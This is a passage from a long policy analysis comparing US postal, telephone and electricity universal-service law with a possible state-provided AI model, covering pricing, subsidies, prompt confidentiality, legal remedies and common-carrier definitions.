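The Postal Regulatory Commission's *FY 2025 Annual Report* traces the Postal Service's general duty to section 101 of Title 39, the postal part of the US Code. That section requires it to provide "prompt, reliable, and efficient services to patrons in all areas" and to serve all communities. The section, reproduced in OpenJurist's *Title 39*, also forbids it to close a small post office solely for running at a deficit. Section 403, reproduced in Justia's *2020 US Code*, requires it to serve "as nearly as practicable" the entire population. Where the Postal Service does not deliver to someone's address, it provides a free post office box. The operator of an AI model could do something similar for people without an internet connection, such as providing terminals in libraries.

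Section 403(c), quoted in FindLaw's *39 U.S.C. § 403*, forbids "any undue or unreasonable discrimination among users of the mails" and any undue preference. The wording closely resembles the railway rule of 1887, but this rule binds a government operator. Title 39 must specifically authorise any exception, so charities, libraries and newspapers get cheaper postage through Congress rather than at a postmaster's discretion.

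The Postal Service can still bargain with large customers. For letters and other products that it dominates, the pricing rules in OpenJurist's *Title 39* favour special agreements only when they are open "on public and reasonable terms to similarly situated mailers". Rules for parcels, where private carriers compete, are much looser. Robert Taub, the Commission's vice chairman, told a House subcommittee in *Taub Written Testimony* (2026) that the Commission had reviewed 1,719 customised agreements in a year, many with volume discounts. Its main concern with parcels is that they cover their own costs, so that letter customers, who cannot switch to another carrier, do not subsidise them.

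The statute is much vaguer about how good the service has to be. Apart from requiring delivery six days a week, Congress has never defined universal service, according to Taub. The Commission identified seven things a definition should cover: the area served, the range of products, access points such as post offices, delivery, price, quality and enforcement. Without a definition, the Postal Service largely decides for itself what service to provide. In 2021 it proposed allowing up to two more days to deliver 38.5 per cent of first-class mail. It has to ask the Commission for an opinion before making such a change nationwide, but it can ignore that opinion. The Commission has since found that the Postal Service's reorganisation slowed mail most in rural areas, and no category of first-class mail met its delivery target in fiscal 2024.

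An AI operator could lower quality even more easily, by sending requests to a smaller model at busy times or shortening answers, and few users could tell. Taub wants Congress to set the criteria for universal service and let the Commission write and periodically revise the definition. That would suit AI, since a regulator could raise the minimum standard as models improve without waiting for a new statute.

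### One price for any distance

Before 1840, British postage depended on distance and the number of sheets, and the recipient usually paid. Rowland Hill argued in an 1837 pamphlet that these charges had little to do with cost. He calculated that the Post Office spent about one thirty-sixth of a penny carrying a letter the 400 miles from London to Edinburgh, but charged more than a shilling, or twelve pence. Most of the expense came from handling letters at each end. Clerks had to count the sheets and work out the charge, and carriers had to collect the money at the door.

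Hill proposed one low price for the whole country, which the sender would pay in advance. This was simpler for the public and saved work, because a clerk could check a stamp at a glance. The penny post began in January 1840 and covered letters of up to half an ounce. The number of letters rose from about 76 million in 1839 to about 169 million in 1840. But Hill had been too optimistic about the finances. Postal profits fell by roughly two-thirds in the first year and took more than twenty years to recover.

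The United States stopped charging for letters by distance in 1863, and the law still requires a uniform rate. The Postal Regulatory Commission estimates that uniform letter rates cost the Postal Service only $73 million in fiscal 2024. This estimate measures what the Postal Service could gain by offering discounts to bulk mailers who bring their letters close to the destination, not the cost of reaching a remote farm. Still, it fits Hill's point that distance accounts for little of the cost of an ordinary letter.

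Distance matters even less for a model. Once people are online, answering a question from a mountain village costs the operator practically the same as answering one from the capital, so a government can charge one price nationwide at almost no expense.

A single price per message is harder to sustain, because messages differ so much in size. At the illustrative cost of one dollar per million tokens, an exchange of 1,600 tokens costs 0.16 cents, but a programmer's request to work through a large body of code might use 5 million tokens and cost $5. If one request in a thousand is like the programmer's, the operator has to charge about 0.66 cents per request to break even. Everyone else then pays about four times what their requests cost, while the programmer gets $5 of computing for less than a cent. Other programmers would soon notice and send similar requests, and the price would have to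 rise again.

Hill's penny rate had a weight limit because heavier mail costs more to carry. Postal prices are the same for all places and people, but they rise with weight. The equivalent for AI is a uniform price per token, perhaps with a free basic allowance, so that everyone gets the same terms but longer requests cost more. However, models often split text in less common languages into more tokens than the same text in English, so speakers of a minority language could pay more for the same question. A government that wants equal treatment would have to adjust the allowance or choose a model that handles its national languages efficiently.

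### Paying for unprofitable addresses

A carrier walks the same route whether a house gets one letter or five, so each letter costs more to deliver where houses get little mail or are far apart. Under a uniform price, profits from some routes have to cover the losses on others. A competitor without a duty to serve everyone could take the profitable routes at a lower price and leave the Postal Service with the rest.

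Congress prevents this with two monopolies. It is a crime for anyone but the Postal Service to carry most letters, and only the Postal Service may put mail in a mailbox. Letter customers have few alternatives, so the Postal Service can charge them more than the direct cost of their letters and spend the difference on the shared network of carriers, vehicles and post offices. Letters were an especially good source of money for the network because each one brought in much more than its direct cost.

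The Postal Regulatory Commission puts the cost of universal service at about $6.6 billion for fiscal 2024:

| Obligation | Estimated cost, $ million |
|---|---|
| Delivering on six days a week instead of five | 3,351 |
| Reduced rates for charities and other preferred mailers | 1,217 |
| Keeping small post offices open | 840 |
| Postal Inspection Service, which investigates mail crime | 593 |
| Losses on newspapers and magazines | 338 |
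| Air freight to remote parts of Alaska | 134 |
| Uniform letter rates | 73 |
| Free post office boxes | 39 |

It values the two monopolies at $5.9 billion, which would cover most of this cost. The estimate rests on an imaginary competitor that delivers three days a week, costs 10 per cent less to run than the Postal Service and offers a 10 per cent discount. It assumes this competitor would take all the mail it legally could on every route where it would make a profit. Depending on how favourable the assumptions are, the value ranges from $130 million to $11.6 billion, and the central estimate for the previous year was $3.7 billion. The cost estimate also leaves out most of the loss on unprofitable delivery routes. The figures are therefore a better guide to which kinds of obligation are expensive than to whether the monopolies pay for them.

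This method of funding would be very hard to copy for AI. A government would have to ban private models to make its customers captive, and few democracies would consider that. Without a ban, if it overcharged businesses to subsidise light users, the businesses could move to a private supplier. That leaves taxes or a levy on the industry, like the universal service funds that support telephone networks. Tax funding lets legislators see the subsidy and vote on it, but it also lets them cut it every year.

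### When people stop writing

American mail volume fell from a peak of 213 billion pieces in fiscal 2006 to 109 billion in fiscal 2025, or roughly two pieces per delivery day for each of about 170 million addresses. The carrier still has to pass every house, and the number of addresses keeps growing. Taub reports that costs that cannot be assigned to a particular product rose from 41 to 49 per cent of total costs in five years.

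The Postal Service responded mainly by raising prices. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *The OIG's Oversight of the U.S. Postal Service's Delivering for America Plan* (2026) reports seven increases in five years, which together raised rates by about 50 per cent on the products the service dominates. Volume fell by about 16 per cent, and revenue from those products grew by only 9 per cent. Email and online billing would have replaced much of this mail anyway, but higher prices give the remaining customers another reason to leave.

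In November 2026 the Postal Service reported a loss of $6.5 billion for the fiscal year, down from $9 billion the year before. *USPS warns of major changes to post offices and mail delivery* (Tom Sanders, Newsweek, 2026) reports that 70 per cent of routes and about 58 per cent of post offices lose money. Postmaster General David Steiner warned of "drastic changes" in the number of post offices unless Congress relaxed the agency's retirement obligations or provided money.

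Universal service accounts for only part of the Postal Service's financial trouble. According to the USPS Office of Inspector General, the agency lost $30.8 billion between fiscal 2021 and 2025, more than two-thirds of it from costs outside managers' control, such as those caused by inflation, interest rates and actuarial assumptions. The Commission has postponed the crisis by letting the agency skip minimum retirement payments, which could free $15 billion by 2030. Taub objects to simply lending the agency more money. He thinks Congress should first decide what service the country needs and then pay for it.

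Britain has reduced its universal postal service duty through published rules, so users can look up what service they are still entitled to. Parliament requires Royal Mail, a private company since 2013, to deliver letters six days a week at a uniform price. In July 2025 the regulator, Ofcom, kept this schedule for first-class letters but allowed second-class delivery on alternate weekdays. It also lowered the share of first-class letters that must arrive the next working day from 93 to 90 per cent and added limits on very late mail.

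Denmark went further with a law that took effect in 2024, which opened the postal market and removed the universal service duty from PostNord, the company owned by the Swedish and Danish states. Letter volume had fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2000, largely because public bodies and banks now write to people through an official digital mailbox. PostNord delivered its last Danish letters on 30 December 2025, ending a state service that had begun in 1624. A private company, DAO, still delivers letters. But people who cannot use the digital mailbox, many of them elderly or disabled, depend on letters the most, and they had the least influence over whether volume fell. A government that closes a public AI model because most people use a private one would similarly take the service away from those who depend on it most.

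The post runs short of money when people use it less, because its network costs almost the same to run however much mail it carries. A free model's budget is more at risk from rising use, which makes the model more expensive to run. If the treasury can't pay for the promised allowance, it seems better to follow the British approach and have the regulator announce a smaller one than to let the service slow down.

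### What the post may refuse to carry

Control of the mail gave American officials a way to punish publications they disliked. In 1943 the Postmaster General withdrew cheap second-class postage from *Esquire*, a men's magazine known for its drawings of women. He argued that Congress had meant the low rate for publications that contributed to the public good, and that *Esquire* did not qualify, though he did not claim it was legally obscene. Paying the ordinary rate would have cost the magazine about $500,000 a year.

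The Supreme Court ruled against his successor in *Hannegan v. Esquire* (1946). Congress had granted the rate to broad categories of publication, including literature and the arts, and the justices found no sign that it wanted a postmaster to judge their quality. The decision interpreted a statute, so Congress could in theory have changed the rule, but the Court made clear that such a power would raise serious constitutional doubts. The case is relevant to AI because the government targeted *Esquire*'s postal rate while still letting it use the mail. An AI operator could penalize a critic in the same way, by withdrawing a discount or a larger quota.

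*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) concerned a smaller burden. A 1962 law required the Post Office to hold unsealed foreign mail that officials considered communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, who published pamphlets, sued after the Post Office held a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to him. The Court struck the law down under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It reasoned that many people, especially those in sensitive jobs, would be afraid to ask the government for material that officials had labelled propaganda. A public model that required users to identify themselves and tick a box before it discussed a lawful but unpopular political movement would create much the same fear.

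Officials can refuse some mail. Section 3001 of Title 39, in the edition published by GovInfo (2009), defines most of the banned matter by citing specific criminal laws, which cover things such as explosives, poisons, lottery material, fraud and obscenity. OpenJurist's *Title 39* shows that the section also excludes items that are too large or heavy for their class or would spoil on the way. Some of these bans restrict words rather than dangerous objects. The obscenity ban descends from the Comstock Act of 1873, which officials long used against information about contraception, so a list of banned matter can be repressive even when it is published.

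The legislature at least decides what goes on the list, and courts can check whether an official has gone beyond it. A state-run model could have a similar list of refused uses, such as help with building weapons or committing fraud, but it would cover only what users ask for. A post office does not write the letters it carries, so these cases offer little guidance on how a state should choose a model's own answers. Public libraries and broadcasters have faced that problem more directly.

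### Sealed letters and prompts

The post cannot fully enforce its list because it may not read sealed letters. In *Ex parte Jackson* (1878) the Supreme Court held that officials need a warrant to open a sealed letter, just as they would to search papers in the owner's home. The subsection of Title 39 that requires a uniform letter rate also protects letters sealed against inspection. Without a warrant or the addressee's permission, postal workers may open such a letter only to find an address where they can deliver it. The outside of a letter has much less protection. The Postal Service photographs it during sorting, and the images can reveal who writes to whom.

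People tell AI models about illnesses, debts and quarrels at work, often in more detail than they would put in a letter. If the state runs the model, it holds these prompts and also has the power to tax, prosecute and deport. The journalist Max Read, in *What if the Post Office had its own A.I. model?*, sees privacy as a possible strength of public platforms. He imagined a public social network bound by First Amendment principles, where the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, would explicitly protect user data.

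Legal protection is less certain for prompts to a government model. The Fourth Amendment protects a letter on its way to somebody else, but after it arrives, the recipient can show it to the police, and the sender usually has no constitutional objection. A prompt to a government model has no recipient other than the government, so a prosecutor could argue that the user wrote to the government. Courts might reject that argument because people who ask a model about a rash do not think they are reporting to an official, but users should not have to rely on courts to do so.

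A mail carrier needs only the address to deliver a letter, but a model has to process the whole message to answer it. Many services also keep conversations so that users can return to them, while a post office keeps no copy of a letter. Operators also look for dangerous use, which they could not do under complete secrecy. Anthropic, for example, had to examine some of what criminals did with its models in order to report on them.

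The postal rule therefore supports a duty of confidentiality, but with different terms. The duty could follow the exception for undeliverable letters, which lets workers look inside for only one purpose. The law could let the operator's computers process a prompt to answer it and to screen for a published list of serious dangers. Staff could read a conversation only if the screening flagged it or the user asked for help. Other agencies would need a warrant, with a narrow exception for an immediate threat to life. The operator would delete conversations that users had not chosen to save, and would need users' permission to train a model on conversations. The law should also protect records of who used the service and when, since they can reveal as much as the outside of an envelope.

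Automatic screening is still more intrusive than anything the post does to ordinary letters. It will flag some innocent people, and a government could later widen the list of dangers. Requiring legislation for each addition would slow this but not stop a determined majority.

### Suing a state operator

Equal-treatment rules do little for a customer who cannot enforce them. Lebene Konan, a Black landlord, rented out rooms in two houses she owned in Euless, Texas. She says that, starting in 2020, postal workers withheld or returned mail addressed to her and her tenants because they disliked a Black person owning the houses and renting rooms to white people. She turned to private carriers and lost tenants. After her administrative complaints failed, she sued for damages in 2022. The government disputes her account, but the courts had to assume it was true when deciding whether the case could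 proceed.

The federal government is immune from lawsuits unless it consents. In the Federal Tort Claims Act, it consented to damages claims for many wrongs by federal employees, but the Act excludes claims arising from the "loss, miscarriage, or negligent transmission" of mail. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held 5–4 in *Postal Service v. Konan* that this exclusion covers mail that workers intentionally withhold.

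In the majority opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that mail "miscarries" whenever it fails to arrive properly, whatever the cause, and that people suffer a "loss" when somebody deliberately keeps their property. He also noted that the Postal Service carries over 300 million pieces of mail a day and receives about 335,000 complaints a year. Dallas explains in *Court holds that U.S. Postal Service can't be sued over intentionally misdelivered mail* that the exclusion was meant to spare the government endless lawsuits over inevitable delivery problems.

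Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by two liberal colleagues and the conservative Neil Gorsuch, replied that people lose mail when it slips behind a drawer, not when they throw it away. She argued that Congress would not have written "negligent" before "transmission" if it had wanted to protect deliberate wrongdoing. She also doubted that a ruling for Konan would flood the courts, because other parts of the Act already block many claims. Her reading seems more natural, but the majority's is now the law. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the exclusion bars all of Konan's claims, and Syracuse Law Review's *Supreme Court holds that the U.S. Postal Service Enjoys Immunity* notes that the exclusion's effect on deliberately destroyed mail may need further litigation. Lower courts had already dismissed Konan's separate race discrimination claims against the workers, and the Supreme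 Court declined to review that decision.

Customers have other remedies. Lamont and *Esquire* both sought court orders against the government's conduct, not damages, and *Konan* does not bar such suits. Anyone can also complain to the Postal Regulatory Commission that the Postal Service has broken section 403(c). The Commission has 90 days to open a case or dismiss the complaint, and the loser can appeal to a federal court. One pending dispute is about whether two buildings are dormitories or apartments, which affects how residents get their mail. The Commission can order the Postal Service to comply and fine it for deliberate violations, but the fines go to the Treasury, so a landlord who has already lost her tenants would get nothing from them.

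An AI agency could not use the postal exclusion, which covers only letters and postal matter. But its users might find it harder to sue than Konan did, because the Tort Claims Act allows a claim only where state law would make a private person liable in similar circumstances. Withholding someone's letters can count as taking their property, but closing an AI account does not take anything the user clearly owns. The Act also excludes claims for misrepresentation, which would probably defeat many complaints about false answers. A private contractor running the model would not normally share the government's immunity, though its terms of use could limit what it had to pay.

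A legislature that promises equal access to a public model should therefore write the remedy into the same law. The majority's worry about scale is reasonable for outages and poor answers, since a national service would produce vast numbers of both, but it is much weaker when an operator deliberately shuts out a particular person. Then the law could require the operator to give its reasons and let an independent body restore the account within days. If the exclusion was deliberate and unlawful, the law could also provide a fixed payment, so that the user would not have to prove the value of the answers she never received.

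## Telephone and internet access: subsidised service and what counts as carriage

American telephone law, like postal law, had to settle how to pay for service to unprofitable addresses, but private companies ran the telephone industry. In the Communications Act of 1934, Congress created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and told it to make wire and radio communication available, as far as possible, "to all the people of the United States" at reasonable charges. Disputes under the Act and its 1996 amendments have centred on three questions that a state-provided AI model also raises: who pays for a subsidised service, how good it has to be, and which suppliers count as carriers.

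### From hidden subsidies to a fund

A telephone line costs more per household in the countryside because fewer customers share the fixed costs. For decades regulators dealt with this by setting some prices above cost and others below. AT&T's Bell System dominated local and long-distance service, so it could use revenue from the higher prices to cover losses on the lower ones. Long-distance callers subsidised local service, businesses subsidised homes, and city customers subsidised rural ones. The Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) repeats a textbook example, in which a New York brokerage firm's long-distance calls helped pay for the local service of homeowners in Fishkill, a small town up the Hudson.

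As with the post, this cross-subsidy worked only while customers had no other provider, and it weakened once rivals such as MCI could sell long-distance calls. In the 1980s the FCC began to charge long-distance carriers openly and pass the money to high-cost areas. The FCC also started Lifeline, which reduces the phone bills of poor households. In 1996 Congress opened the industry further to competition and replaced the remaining hidden subsidies with explicit payments, now made through the Universal Service Fund.

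The Fund spends about $8 billion a year on rural networks, Lifeline, and discounts for schools, libraries and rural health care. Carriers contribute a percentage of their revenue from interstate and international calls. The FCC sets this percentage, the contribution factor, every quarter by dividing the Fund's expected spending by the carriers' expected revenue. If expected spending is $2 billion and expected revenue is $5 billion, the factor is 40 per cent. Carriers may pass the charge on, so a customer with $10 of interstate calls could pay $4 more.

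If call revenue then falls to $4 billion and the Fund still needs $2 billion, the factor rises to 50 per cent. The actual factor has risen in a similar way. It was 25.2 per cent at the start of 2022, and the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC, 2026), the private non-profit that administers the Fund, puts it at 42 per cent for the last quarter of 2026. Neenan (2026), in *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027*, reports that the next factor will be the third record in a row. Much of the Fund's money now goes to broadband, but the levy still falls on voice calls, and people make fewer and fewer of those over the carriers' own services.

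A levy on AI companies could go wrong in the same way. If a legislature taxed only chatbot subscriptions, and customers moved to software that uses models in the background, the rate would have to keep rising as subscription revenue shrank. A levy on all revenue from running models would last longer. At the illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, ten questions a day for each of 50 million residents would cost a little under $300 million a year. A 1 per cent levy would cover that in a country where AI suppliers earned $30 billion a year.

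### Lifeline

Lifeline takes up to $9.25 a month off an eligible household's broadband bill, or up to $5.25 off a voice-only bill. Subscribers on tribal lands can get up to $34.25 off. A household qualifies if its income is at or below 135 per cent of the federal poverty guidelines, or if a member takes part in a programme such as Medicaid. The Congressional Research Service's *The Universal Service Fund’s Lifeline Program and High Cost Program* (2026) puts participation at roughly 22 per cent, with 8.2 million subscribers among about 37.6 million eligible households.

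About 29 million eligible households go without the discount. Some probably don't know about it, and all would have to apply, prove that they qualify and find a participating company. The discount is also small. The FCC has not raised it since 2016, and a separate federal programme that helped with internet bills ended in June 2024. Probably the best argument for giving everyone a free AI allowance is that it would need no means test, though some of the money would go to people who would have paid for a model anyway.

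Checks against fraud can reduce participation further. The FCC's inspector general found that between 2020 and 2025, Lifeline companies in states that ran their own eligibility checks received about $5 million for dead people and $5.5 million for duplicate enrolments. Lifeline pays out $76 million a month if every current subscriber gets the full $9.25, so the losses found over those six years equal about four days of benefits. The FCC has asked for comment on tighter controls on addresses where several people claim. Consumer advocates object that residents of shelters, assisted living centres and apartment buildings often share an address without being one household. An AI operator would face a similar problem if people opened several accounts to get more tokens, and a strict identity check would shut out some of those who most need the service. An allowance for each person would at least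 avoid disputes over who belongs to which household.

Lifeline households can use their discount with any carrier that regulators have approved. A government could fund AI in the same way, with a monthly credit that residents spend with any approved company. At one dollar per million tokens, a monthly credit of $9.25 would cover about 190 exchanges a day, each 1,600 tokens long. Officials would have less influence over the answers than if they ran the only free model. But they would also have less control over quality, and suppliers might raise their prices whenever the credit went up.

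### The Fund in court

Consumers' Research, a non-profit group, argued that the contributions were taxes and that Congress had unconstitutionally given away its power by setting no maximum rate. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three in June 2025. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that the statute requires contributions to be "sufficient" for the programmes, so the FCC may collect neither too little nor too much. This requirement constrains the FCC because the statute also specifies who can benefit and what sort of service they can receive. The majority also accepted the role of USAC, which makes recommendations while the FCC makes the final decision.

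In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled against the Fund on a different ground. It held in *Consumers’ Research v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026) that the FCC had broken the Government Corporation Control Act by creating USAC without specific authorisation from Congress, and it cancelled the contribution factor for the last quarter of 2025. Lide and Stokes (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC*, point out that the ruling directly affects only that factor, but that its reasoning threatens USAC itself, which has run the Fund for nearly thirty years. Consumer groups plan to challenge the ruling.

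A legislature that creates a public AI service should specify in the statute which body runs the service, who is entitled to use it, what it must do and what limits any levy, even if its officials might prefer less detail. If an agency improvises these arrangements, a court may undo them long after people have come to depend on them.

### Which model must the state supply?

Section 254(c), reproduced in OpenJurist's *47 U.S.C. § 254*, defines universal service as "an evolving level of telecommunications services" that the FCC must establish periodically. When it decides what to support, the FCC has to consider how far a service meets four criteria:

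- It is essential to education, public health or public safety.
- A substantial majority of residential customers already subscribe to it through their own market choices.
- Carriers are deploying it in public networks.
- It is consistent with the public interest.

The Supreme Court treated whether a service is essential and whether many households buy it as separate conditions, so the FCC can fund only services that meet both.

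The majority test keeps the subsidised service somewhat behind the best on the market. Lifeline first subsidised telephone calls and shifted towards broadband only in 2016, when most American homes already had it. The FCC planned to end most support for voice-only service in December 2021. But some people still rely on a plain telephone, and USAC's *Program Data* records a decision in 2025 to continue that support until at least December 2026. A government that replaces its AI model should expect some users to need the old one for a while. For example, a charity may have built and tested a form-filling tool on it.

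By this standard, a state would offer a model close to what most residents already use. It would not have to offer a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence. Suppose a frontier model costs $10 per million tokens and an ordinary one costs $1. A budget that covers ten questions a day for each resident on the ordinary model would cover only one on the frontier model. For a question about a bus pass, the difference in quality may hardly matter.

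The argument for supplying the best service is stronger for AI than it was for telephones. A tenant who uses a weak model to fight an eviction may face a landlord with a frontier model, and the difference could decide the case, whereas a cheap handset makes calls just as well when a neighbour owns an expensive one. However, landlords could already hire better lawyers, and governments that pay for legal aid don't promise everyone the best lawyer in the country.

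Section 254 lets the FCC designate services for schools, libraries and health care providers beyond those it supports for households. A government could make a similar compromise by giving clinics, schools and legal aid offices a frontier model, and giving every resident an ordinary model plus a few frontier requests a month. The section also forbids schools and libraries to resell their discounted service. A public AI service would need this rule even more, because anyone with a subsidised account could resell its tokens through an app.

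The majority test is hard to apply to AI because many people use free versions of commercial models, and choosing a free product is weaker evidence of its value than paying for one. The state's own model would also distort the measurement, because once everybody has it, residents who settle for it because it is free would count as evidence that it is good enough. A regulator could instead look at what people pay for, or at what people use in similar countries without a free state model.

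Popularity is also weak evidence of safety. If the most widely used model misreads the dose on one medicine label in fifty, a state should aim for better. A better way to define the service would be a published list of tasks, such as explaining a hospital letter or completing a benefits form in any national language. The state's model would have to do these at least as well as the model most residents use, and stay below a fixed error rate where mistakes can injure people. Section 254 has a similar standard for rural customers, who should get services "reasonably comparable" to those in cities. A regulator would have to repeat the comparison every few months, since the two decades between the 1996 amendments and Lifeline's extension to broadband would be far too long an interval for AI.

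An evolving standard can also justify ending a subsidy. By mid-2025 nearly every location on the FCC's broadband map counted as served by satellite. SpaceX, which sells satellite internet, argues that these locations no longer need rural broadband support. A company with a free chatbot could make the same argument against a public model. The regulator would then have to ask whether the chatbot performs the listed tasks well enough, and whether the company could start charging for it at short notice.

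### The legal definition of carriage

The Communications Act reserves its strictest duties, including just and non-discriminatory charges, for common carriers. A company is a common carrier only to the extent that it provides a telecommunications service. The Act, as published by GovInfo, defines telecommunications as transmitting "information of the user's choosing" between points that the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". A telecommunications service offers this transmission to the public for a fee. An information service instead offers a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing, retrieving, utilizing" information or making it available.

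The federal appeals court in Washington had drawn a similar distinction in 1976, in two cases called *NARUC v. FCC*, brought by the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners. Together the cases set a two-part test for a common carrier. First, it must offer to serve everyone indifferently, rather than decide customer by customer whether to deal and on what terms. Second, its customers must be able to send messages of their own design and choosing. A radio company that negotiates separately with a few chosen clients fails the first part. A television channel that picks its own programmes fails the second, however many people can watch it.

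### Net neutrality

Internet providers fought over these definitions for two decades. Net neutrality rules forbid a provider to block or slow particular websites, or to favour those that pay. Courts held that the FCC could impose such rules only on common carriers, so its power to do so depended on how it classified broadband. In 2002 it classified cable internet as an information service, and the Supreme Court accepted this in 2005. The FCC reclassified broadband as telecommunications in 2015, then reversed itself in 2018 and again in 2024. An appeals court upheld both the 2015 and the 2018 decisions, because judges at the time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in June 2024.

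The judges in the Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) therefore had to find the best reading of the statute themselves. The FCC considered a broadband provider a "dumb pipe" that carries data between its customers and the websites they visit. The judges held that broadband is an information service because the provider offers customers a capability to acquire, store and use information, and they set aside the 2024 rules. This reading is open to doubt, because a customer who watches a film on Netflix gets the film from Netflix and only the connection from the internet provider. State net neutrality laws remain in effect, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* notes.

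The court was interpreting a statute, so its ruling does not settle whether neutrality is good policy. Congress had never said plainly whether broadband was carriage, so the FCC adopted or repealed the rules depending on which party controlled it. A legislature that wants a public AI model to serve everyone equally should state that duty directly and not rely on a regulator to fit the model into an old category.

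### Why a model's answer is not carriage

Suppose a tenant pastes an eviction notice into the state's model and asks what it means and how to reply. She chooses the words she sends, but they go only to the operator's computers, so she has not specified a second point for delivery. She does not choose the information in the reply, because she asked without knowing the answer. The content changes too, because the model turns a legal notice into an explanation and a draft letter. If the service is free, it also fails the fee requirement.

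Any one of these failures would take the model outside the definition. The model fits the competing category, information service, almost word for word, because it generates, transforms and processes information. It also fails the second part of the *NARUC* test, since the tenant did not design the letter. Translation and spelling correction come closer to carriage because they keep the user's meaning, but they still change the form of the text. After the Sixth Circuit decision, even a company that delivers every byte unaltered can fall outside the definition, so a model that writes new text is much easier to exclude.

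### Separating access from answers

The strongest reply is that a duty to serve has never depended on carrying messages. An innkeeper owed travellers a bed, and a power company owes its customers electricity. A legislature can require an AI operator to open accounts for everyone, give them equal quotas, run one queue and publish its prices, without regulating the model's answers. In 1980 the FCC drew a similar line between basic telephone transmission, which it regulated, and the data-processing services that ran over it, which it left largely alone. Telephone companies that sold both had to offer transmission to competing data services on equal terms.

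Tech Policy Press would put the duty on rented computing, lower in the supply chain, because a cloud company can meter it easily and sell every customer the same thing. Attempts to treat search engines and social media as common carriers have run into legal trouble, partly because these services tailor what each user sees. An operator can meter an AI model's tokens as easily as computing time, but the model's answers differ from user to user, as search results and social media feeds do.

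Access also has to cover what customers connect to the service. The Bell System long forbade customers to attach other companies' equipment to its lines, until the FCC began to open the network with its 1968 *Carterfone* decision. Lawrence, then a US antitrust official, notes in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* that the number of equipment makers nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972, and that new products such as answering machines, fax machines and computer modems followed. If a government offered its model only through an official chat window, it would have a similar veto over what others could build. With an API and published technical standards, a charity could make a tool for blind users without first asking the government's permission.

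Access to the service is harder to separate from the answers it gives when the model refuses a request. Suppose the operator has quietly instructed the model to be more cautious with users from one region. Everyone has an account and the same quota, but users in that region get a worse service. A regulator could test for this by sending the same 1,000 questions from accounts in two regions. If the model refuses 20 from one region and 90 from the other, the gap is far too large to be chance, and the regulator can prove unequal treatment without deciding which questions the model should have answered.

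A model that refuses to answer anyone's questions about a minister's finances would pass this test, so a legislature also has to decide how far officials may influence the model's answers.

The duty to give access might have another legal basis. In *Off the Rails*, a history of common carrier law, Ray argues that courts once imposed duties on two grounds. Some businesses offered to carry people or goods for the public at large. Others had accepted a privilege from the government, such as a legal monopoly, the power to take land for their lines, or public funding, and owed the public equal service in return. Ray would count internet providers as carriers because of their government privileges, but would not count social media platforms as carriers on either ground. The government privilege ground also seems to cover a contractor that runs a public AI model with public money, even though it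 carries nothing. However, Ray is proposing a way to clarify a confused doctrine, and courts may not adopt it.

### The free-speech objection

Private companies can object on constitutional grounds to carriage duties that affect content. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that restricted large social media platforms' power to remove posts and ban users. Both states defended the laws by calling the platforms common carriers. One federal appeals court ruled against Florida's law, and another upheld Texas's.

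In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court set both decisions aside and sent the cases back because neither court had properly considered everything the laws covered. The majority still said that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed, so a state cannot make it carry messages it would rather exclude just to give the public a better balance of views. As Ray notes, the majority did not mention common carriers. Justice Samuel Alito criticised the omission, and Justice Clarence Thomas wanted the lower courts to consider the common carrier doctrine when they reconsidered the cases.

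A private AI developer could argue from *Moody* that choosing training data and deciding which answers to reward are editorial decisions, like a newspaper's. This objection would be serious against a law that dictated a model's answers, but much weaker against one like the AI neutrality proposal, which concerns the terms on which customers get access. The developer could lose even against a law that dictated answers. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Moody*, questioned whether a platform that leaves an AI tool to decide which posts are hateful is still expressing any person's views.

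It is also unclear how much free speech protection a true common carrier has. Ray describes three possibilities. Courts could hold the carrier to the First Amendment as if it were part of the government, let its duty to serve override its right to exclude speakers, or give it the same speech protection as other businesses.

A state operator cannot raise the developer's objection. The First Amendment protects private parties from the government, so an agency has no free-speech right against the legislature that created it. If the law requires the agency to accept every resident and treat users alike whatever their politics, the agency cannot refuse because it dislikes some users' opinions. Its closest equivalent is the government speech doctrine, which lets the state choose its own message. Officials might use that doctrine to defend a slanted answer against a user's lawsuit, but it would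 not entitle them to disobey a statute.

The law is less clear when a government hires a company to run the public model, because the company is still a private party with its own speech rights. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that a private non-profit that ran New York's public access television channels did not have to obey the First Amendment as a government body would. A resident whose account a contractor closed might therefore have no constitutional claim against the company, and the company might challenge any rules about the model's answers that the legislature added later. A government can largely prevent both problems by writing the duties into the original contract and giving residents the right to enforce them. The company then accepts the duties as part of a job it chose to bid for, and can still run its own commercial model as it likes.

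## Electricity: setting prices in regulated and state-owned companies

The railway law of 1887 required "reasonable and just" charges but gave no method for calculating them. American electricity regulators had to find one, because in most places one company owned the wires and customers could not buy power from anyone else. New York and Wisconsin gave state commissions authority over power companies in 1907, and most other states followed. A commission decides how much money the company may collect in a year, and then how to divide that amount among customers. A government that provides an AI model faces the same two decisions, even if taxpayers pay the whole bill.

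### The cost-of-service formula

Under cost-of-service pricing, the commission sets prices so that the company's revenue covers its costs and a permitted profit:

revenue = operating cost + depreciation + taxes + (permitted return × rate base)

Operating cost includes fuel, wages and repairs. Depreciation spreads the purchase price of equipment over its working life. The rate base is the money that investors have put into the equipment and not yet recovered through depreciation, and the permitted return is the percentage they may earn on it. Suppose a power company has annual operating costs of $400 million, depreciation of $100 million and taxes of $50 million. It also has a rate base of $2 billion, and a permitted return of 8 per cent adds $160 million. The company therefore needs to collect $710 million a year from customers. If it expects to sell 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours, the average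 price is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.
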